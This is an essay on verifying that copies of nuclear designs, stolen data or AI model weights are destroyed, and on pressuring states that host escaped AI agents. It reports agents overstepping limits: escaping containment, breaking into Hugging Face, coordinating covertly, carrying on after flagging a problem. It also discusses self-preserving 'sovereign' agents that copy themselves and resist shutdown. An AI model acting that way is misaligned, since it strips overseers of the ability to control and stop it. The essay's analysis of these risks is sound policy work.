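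### The bomb designs on Swiss computers

In 2004 Libya described its warhead papers as "the only such documentation existing in Libya", Disarmament Diplomacy reports. This description did not rule out copies in other countries. That August the IAEA still had to verify that Libya had not passed the design on, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004).

Khan's associates did have other designs. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had made centrifuge parts for the network. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, says that six American intelligence agents visited their home in June 2003, recruited Marco and copied all the electronic files. The Swiss police seized the family's files from 2004 onwards. David Albright's *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*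 (2008) reports that these files included plans for smaller, more advanced nuclear weapons than the one in Libya's papers. Albright adds that the Tinners apparently never told the CIA about these plans, although it was paying them.

In November 2007, under strong American pressure, the Swiss government secretly ordered all the seized evidence destroyed. It said it wanted to keep the plans from terrorists. IAEA experts supervised the work, most of which was done in February 2008 and the rest that June. *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, puts the total at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

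This proved only that those drives no longer held the designs. The parliamentary inquiry noted that prosecutors could never guarantee that they had seized every copy. Investigators had reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities (Crail, *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*). Swiss prosecutors had even overlooked 58 pages of bomb-making information in their own archives, which they found at the end of 2008. The government destroyed these pages only in 2013, after the Tinners' convictions became final (Conseil fédéral, *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner*, 2013).

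Destroying the files may have made other copies harder to find. The IAEA had asked the Swiss to delay destroying the less sensitive papers, because they might identify unknown members of the network, and it got a delay of a few months. The United States had offered in 2006 to store the bomb plans and give Swiss prosecutors access, but the Swiss rejected this as an infringement of their sovereignty. The inquiry concluded that better security would have been enough until the trial. I think this is right, because locking up a copy keeps it from terrorists as effectively as burning it, and preserves the evidence.

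### Criminals paid to delete what they stole

Companies that pay hackers to delete stolen data face the same problem, with even less reason to trust the other side. LockBit was a criminal group that locked victims' files and threatened to publish copies unless they paid. When police from ten countries seized its servers in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the British National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. LockBit may have planned to use the data again or may just not have bothered to delete it, but the victims were exposed either way.

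PowerSchool, an American company that keeps student records for schools, got what looked like better evidence that stolen data had been deleted. A break-in in December 2024 exposed data on more than 60 million students and nine million teachers. The company paid the hacker and received a video that appeared to show the deletion, according to The Record's *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*. One Wisconsin school district passed on to parents the company's assurance "that no additional copies exist" (WPR's *Wisconsin students, school staff information exposed data breach*). In May 2025, school districts began receiving new demands for money based on the same data.

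The video may have been genuine, but it could not prove that the person deleting the files had no other copy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that PowerSchool later admitted there had always been a risk that he did.

A gang has some reason to keep its word, because victims will stop paying if they expect to be blackmailed again. But victims rarely find out whether a gang has kept a copy of their data, so it can usually keep one without damaging its reputation.

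### What can stand in for proof

Inspectors can confirm that a known item is gone, but they cannot confirm that no copy remains. How much a fruitless search should reassure them depends on how likely it was to succeed. If h is the chance, before the search, that something is hidden, and f is the chance that the search would find it if it were there, then the chance that something is hidden after they find nothing is

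h(1 − f) / (1 − hf)

Suppose that h, the chance before a search that something is hidden, is 0.5. A centrifuge plant has buildings, a power supply and traces of uranium, so f, the chance that a search would find it if it were there, might be 0.9. A search that finds nothing then cuts the chance of a hidden plant from 50 to about 9 percent. For a file on a memory stick, f might be 0.02, and the chance falls only to 49.5 percent. Searching more places helps little if the owner can move the stick.

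Access rights raise f, especially when inspectors may visit sites the host has not declared and talk to its scientists, and they work best for things that take up space.

Informants can reveal what no search would find. In 2007 members of Khan's network told the IAEA about Libya's earlier dealings with him, and Libya then supplied the details. But an informant can only report the copies he knows about, and he may hold one himself.

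A penalty for later discovery works on the host's incentives. It makes sense for a host to give up its last copy only if

dF > W

where d is the chance that someone discovers the copy, F is the penalty and W is what the copy is worth to the host. If W is 3 and F is 20, a d of 0.5 is more than enough to make the host give up a plant. For a file with a d of 0.02, the penalty would have to exceed 150. Penalties also discourage late confessions. Iraq's admissions in 1995 mostly convinced people that it was still lying, whereas Libya could correct its declaration in 2007 without being punished. An inspection system probably needs to treat a host that volunteers an omission much better than one that gets caught.

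The most useful substitute is often to control the equipment needed to use a copy. Libya had a warhead design but no way to make the uranium for it. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but never received their rotating parts, and the IAEA judged that Libyan industry could not make weapon components. Once the centrifuges had left the country, a forgotten copy of the design would have been of little use in Libya, but much more dangerous in North Korea, which had its own nuclear programme.

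Equipment controls don't prevent the misuse of stolen school records, because anyone with an email account can use them for blackmail. Copies of AI models are more like the warhead design, because running a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware.

These controls have to last as long as a copy might exist, which could be indefinitely for a computer file. The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 and did not have to return to prison. Albright and Rietz wrote that the American and Swiss governments would have to keep watching them, because people suspected the Tinners still had centrifuge and bomb designs.

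## Whether the same pressure would work on a state hosting AI agents

No state seems to have faced sanctions for hosting an AI agent that was acting outside its developer's control. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers by itself. According to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026), the US Treasury's sanctions office has no separate programme for AI and applies the same ordinary rules to AI services as to consulting or software.

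The American measures closest to this kind of pressure target companies. Steptoe reports that on 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems. The department was worried about data reaching servers in China, and the order applies only to DeepSeek. The March 2026 executive order on states that tolerate cybercrime makes demands of governments, but it concerns criminal organisations, and it is doubtful that an AI agent nobody controls would count as one.

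Any answer has to come from a comparison with the earlier cases. Most of that comparison is the author's reasoning, which has not yet been tested on a state hosting AI agents.

### What the agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part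 in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems running with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic gave a more mundane explanation of its own incident. The instructions told its model, Claude, that there was no internet access and set no limits on where it could go, so Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that Claude carried on after its reasoning had flagged a problem.

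The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in July, when its agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute found no harm from these actions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

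None of this required a host state. In OpenAI's case, the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and someone could ultimately have shut the agents down. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* adds that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get computing power elsewhere. If any state was hosting them, it was presumably the United States.

It is less certain whether agents could set themselves up somewhere else. In 2025 the UK institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities an agent would need to copy itself. Leading models managed many of them but did worse at passing identity checks and staying in operation for long. The tests measured each ability separately in controlled settings, so a good score did not mean that a model could copy itself in the outside world. Those models are well behind today's, though, so the results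 probably understate what current agents can do.

In a November 2026 report for CNAS, Ben Hayum distinguishes the agents of that summer from "sovereign" ones, which could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, he thinks an agent might become sovereign because someone told it to survive, because its task never ended, or because continuing to run was the best way to finish the task. His example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself and reproduce. Agents' abilities were still limited then, he notes, so an agent that needs a foreign host is still a prediction.

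### Three kinds of host

A government could come to host such agents by knowingly running or sheltering them, by claiming them as its own, or without knowing it, if they use data centres on its territory.

| Host | Closest earlier case | What outsiders would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly shelters the agents | Syria and Öcalan | What the host expects to gain or lose |
| Does not know they are there | What Sudan said about the Mubarak suspects | What the host knows and can do |
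| Claims them as its own | Russia and Krasikov, once the Kremlin admitted that he worked for the FSB | The host's willingness to answer for an attack |

A state hosting agents without knowing it is probably the most likely of these cases. According to CNAS (2026), OpenAI apparently did not realise that its models had reached Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the break-in. OpenAI had set up the test and owned the machines, but a government would know far less about what the customers of a private data centre were running.

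Sanctions would give a government that unknowingly hosts AI agents a reason to look for them, but would not make it better able to find them. It would need a warning it could trust and act on. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* recommends a common standard for alerts about agents and an exchange through which the main model and cloud companies could detect and disrupt hostile agents. These proposals were for policymakers in general, but they would suit an unwitting host much better than an embargo.

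A government that adopted an AI agent's attacks as its own would probably become responsible for them, which would turn a dispute about a fugitive into one about an attack by a state. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in 1980, when it held that Iran had become responsible for the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by approving it and keeping it going.

A host government might still claim to control the agents, to discourage others from attacking its data centres or to get credit for a powerful weapon. The claim would be believable, because governments do want such weapons. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes. But the claim might be false, and the government would then find it embarrassing to admit that it could not stop the agents.

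### Knowing what to ask for, and whom

In November 1991 the American and British governments could name two men and the country they were in. An AI agent has no comparable identity, because the same weights can run in many places at once and deleting one copy leaves the others running. Csernatoni and Pawlak observe that it is much harder to establish who did something and who should be held responsible when a few people can set large numbers of machines to work.

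IAPS proposes giving agents that deal with critical infrastructure persistent identifiers that others can verify. An agent outside anyone's control would presumably not carry one, but if most legitimate agents did, defenders would have fewer unidentified agents to investigate.

An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, gives some idea of the harm that a wrong guess about who is behind an attack could do. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times for *Infinite Potential*, with about 50 participants, a third of them current or former officials. The participants played the president's national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know at first who was responsible, and the responses they wanted in the two cases could hardly be combined. If it was China, they regarded the attack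 as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was an agent that nobody controlled, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks.

In the second half of the exercise, the participants learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible. An exercise can show only what people in that position would want to do, and these participants were all Americans or people invited by an American institute. But it does suggest that the United States could lose the partner it needed most if it accused the wrong host.

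Finding the machines may be easier than identifying the culprit, since the weights have to run on hardware somewhere. But copies may be running in many places. Suppose pressure has an 80 percent chance of success with any one host. If five countries host copies and decide independently, the chance that all five shut them down is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten countries it is about 11 percent. A single cloud company might close accounts in several countries at once, which would improve the odds.

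There may also be no obvious government to approach. The paper *Sovereign Agents* (2026) argues that on decentralised infrastructure, responsibility is spread across designers, infrastructure providers, protocol governors and economic participants. The harder that infrastructure is to interrupt, the more independent the agent becomes.

### Why a host might give way quickly

Once outsiders have found the machines, a host has several reasons to cooperate that Libya and the Taliban did not have.

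Large models need chips, electricity and cooling, and somebody has to pay for them. Hyperdimensional calls these running costs the only built-in limit on how far such agents could multiply. Nobody can hide a data centre in the mountains, and its staff are unlikely to fight the police. In the terms used for Lebanon and Hezbollah, the chance that an attempt succeeds (c) would be high for a data centre, and the cost of the attempt (A) would be low.

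Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). A host state may have had no part in the goal or the capability, but it can change the environment by cutting off the machines the agents run on.

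Most hosts also depend on foreign hardware. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that even when countries try to build "sovereign" AI with American help, the advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control. A country cut off from advanced chips has fewer alternatives than Libya, which could sell its oil to Italy when the Americans stopped buying.

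Pressure through this dependence would work slowly, however, because chips already in a data centre keep running for years. The ban on oil equipment for Libya similarly left existing production more or less intact. Such pressure would do much more harm to a host that planned to expand than to one that only needed to keep a few thousand chips running.

The agents may also endanger the host. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bin Laden sent the Taliban money and fighters, but an agent that had broken into foreign companies might break into the host's banks next. V, the value of the guest to the host, could then be negative, and a government that understood this would switch the agents off without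 being threatened.

Shutting down software should also involve less loss of face than handing over a person. Constitutional bans on extradition don't cover computer programs, and no clan or party will avenge one. The government doesn't have to announce that it has acted. Turkey offered Syria a similarly easy way to comply when it told Syria to hand Öcalan over "or kick him out", and Syria expelled him.

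A host that has used the agents for its own crimes is an exception. Outsiders would want the agents' records as well as a shutdown, and participants in the RAND exercise thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of the AI. Those records might incriminate the host's officials, much as the Lockerbie suspects might have incriminated Libya's. L, the host's loss from yielding, would then be high again. Demanding only a shutdown might work faster, but it would mean giving up evidence, as Washington did when it accepted that nobody would interview the two Libyans.

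### Why a shutdown might settle little

Weights are a file, so a host can delete them in front of inspectors and keep a copy. This changes what pressure can achieve.

The host now has three options. If it refuses, it keeps the agents but faces the pressure, and gets V − qS. If it deletes everything, it gets rB − L. If it pretends to delete everything, it gets W + rB − L − dF. As before, W is the hidden copy's value, d is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty. The example below uses invented numbers: V = 6, q = 0.8, r = 0.5, B = 4, L = 2, d = 0.02 and F = 20.

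| Case | Refuse | Delete everything | Keep a secret copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 10, W = 6 | −2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| S = 20, W = 6 | −10 | 0 | 5.6 |
| S = 10, W = 0.3 | −2 | 0 | −0.1 |

Doubling the sanctions makes refusal much worse for the host but doesn't change the advantage of cheating. Pressure can get a host to announce a deletion, but whether the deletion is honest depends on dF and W. In the last row, the host has lost access to the chips it would need to run the copy, so the copy is worth very little and the host does better by deleting it. A running copy is easier to find than one on a memory stick because it uses chips and power, so d would be higher for an active agent than in this example.

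A recent American case shows how little sanctions can do about software that has already been sold. Peter Williams, an employee of an American company, stole several cyber tools made for the US government and selected allies and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned the broker, its owner and several associates, according to HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*. By then Operation Zero had sold the tools to at least one other buyer, so the sanctions could not recover them, though they may discourage future sales.

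Expulsion works even less well against AI agents than it did against bin Laden, who needed a plane and a willing government to get from Sudan to Afghanistan. If a host only closes an agent's account, an agent that can pay for computing power elsewhere might resume work within hours under another name. Outsiders would do better to ask the host to preserve the machines and warn other providers before cutting the agent off.

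A host may also find the agents useful for evading the sanctions. AI can produce false identities and company documents that make it harder to tell who is behind a transaction, as Legal 500 notes. On 28 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and a company over a North Korean scheme in which IT workers earn money for the country's weapons programmes. Six of the workers, who used AI tools and money laundering, brought in more than $750,000, according to UA.News' *US sanctions 10 individuals and company over North Korean IT scheme*.

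That is a small sum for a state, and it is unclear how much of it the workers would have earned without AI. They were also people using tools, not agents working by themselves. But suppose that capable agents helped a host avoid a quarter of its losses from sanctions. With q = 0.8 and S = 10, the expected loss would fall from 8 to 6. If the host then yielded to the pressure, it would lose part of its defence against it. No human guest in the earlier cases provided as much of a defence.

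### A coalition that might include the host

The United States and China have the most advanced AI developers and much of the world's computing power, so agents could easily end up on their territory. Both can also veto Security Council sanctions. If either knowingly sheltered the agents, the response to Russia over Litvinenko would be a better guide than the response to Libya. Other governments would probably do no more than expel some diplomats.

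A shared threat might still hold a coalition together better than the bombing of two airliners did. Italy lost nothing when the Lockerbie suspects stayed in Tripoli, but agents that spread could damage any country with a computer network. The UN panel says AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the Council heard from the heads of AI companies in September 2026, and that Bengio called at the meeting for licensing the most advanced AI.

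Governments do not yet see the risk in the same way. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharply different views, particularly between developed and developing countries. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that at another Council debate in late November, Secretary-General António Guterres named military use, disinformation and an uncontrolled race between companies and states as the three main risks, but not agents escaping from their developers.

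Pressure through chips and cloud services would come mostly from the United States, which could cause resentment. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign governments worried less about what the model could do than about the American "kill switch". The paper suggests that serious harm across borders might bring governments' interests closer together. That may be right, but a coalition that forms after the harm may be too late to find every copy of the agents.

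### Proposals for states that stay outside an agreement

The proposal most like the sanctions on Libya comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors every chip cluster more powerful than about sixteen Nvidia H100s. Members would keep chips from states that did not join and could impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, use sabotage or force.

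If both great powers joined the agreement, a small host would have no one to protect it. But the institute accepts that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. It also designed the limits to stop the building of superhuman AI. A fairly large model can run on one server with eight H100s, so an escaped agent might stay below the threshold.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the opposite assumption, that the great powers will remain rivals. Their idea, as *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it, is an analogue of nuclear deterrence in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Like Turkey's threat to Syria, it needs no coalition. It could apply to a government that ran dangerous agents or claimed them as its own, if outsiders knew which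 data centre to sabotage. It makes little sense against an unwitting host, because nobody can deter a government from doing something it does not know about.

Pressuring a state to stop hosting AI agents would also be harder than deterring it from starting, because it would have to give up something it already had, possibly in public.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways one government could act quickly against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. None of these requires the host state's consent. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage and possible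 nuclear retaliation.

| Proposal | Pressure on the host | Host it suits best | Main weakness against escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | A small state that imports its chips | Small clusters escape monitoring |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Threat to its data centres | A rival that runs or claims the agents | Needs a known target and risks war |
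| Vermeer's options | None, since outsiders act without it | No particular host | Enormous damage for an uncertain result |

CNAS would rather prevent sovereign agents than have to deal with states that host them. Its November report calls for American-led international limits on releasing model weights to the public, and for making people who develop or deploy such agents liable for the harm they cause, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. Hyperdimensional argues that these agents are inevitable regardless of the rules, and that open models might help people defend themselves. It offers little evidence of inevitability, except that its author has met people who say they intend to release agents deliberately. Such people would also be a problem for CNAS's proposal, because courts can hold them liable only if they can be found.
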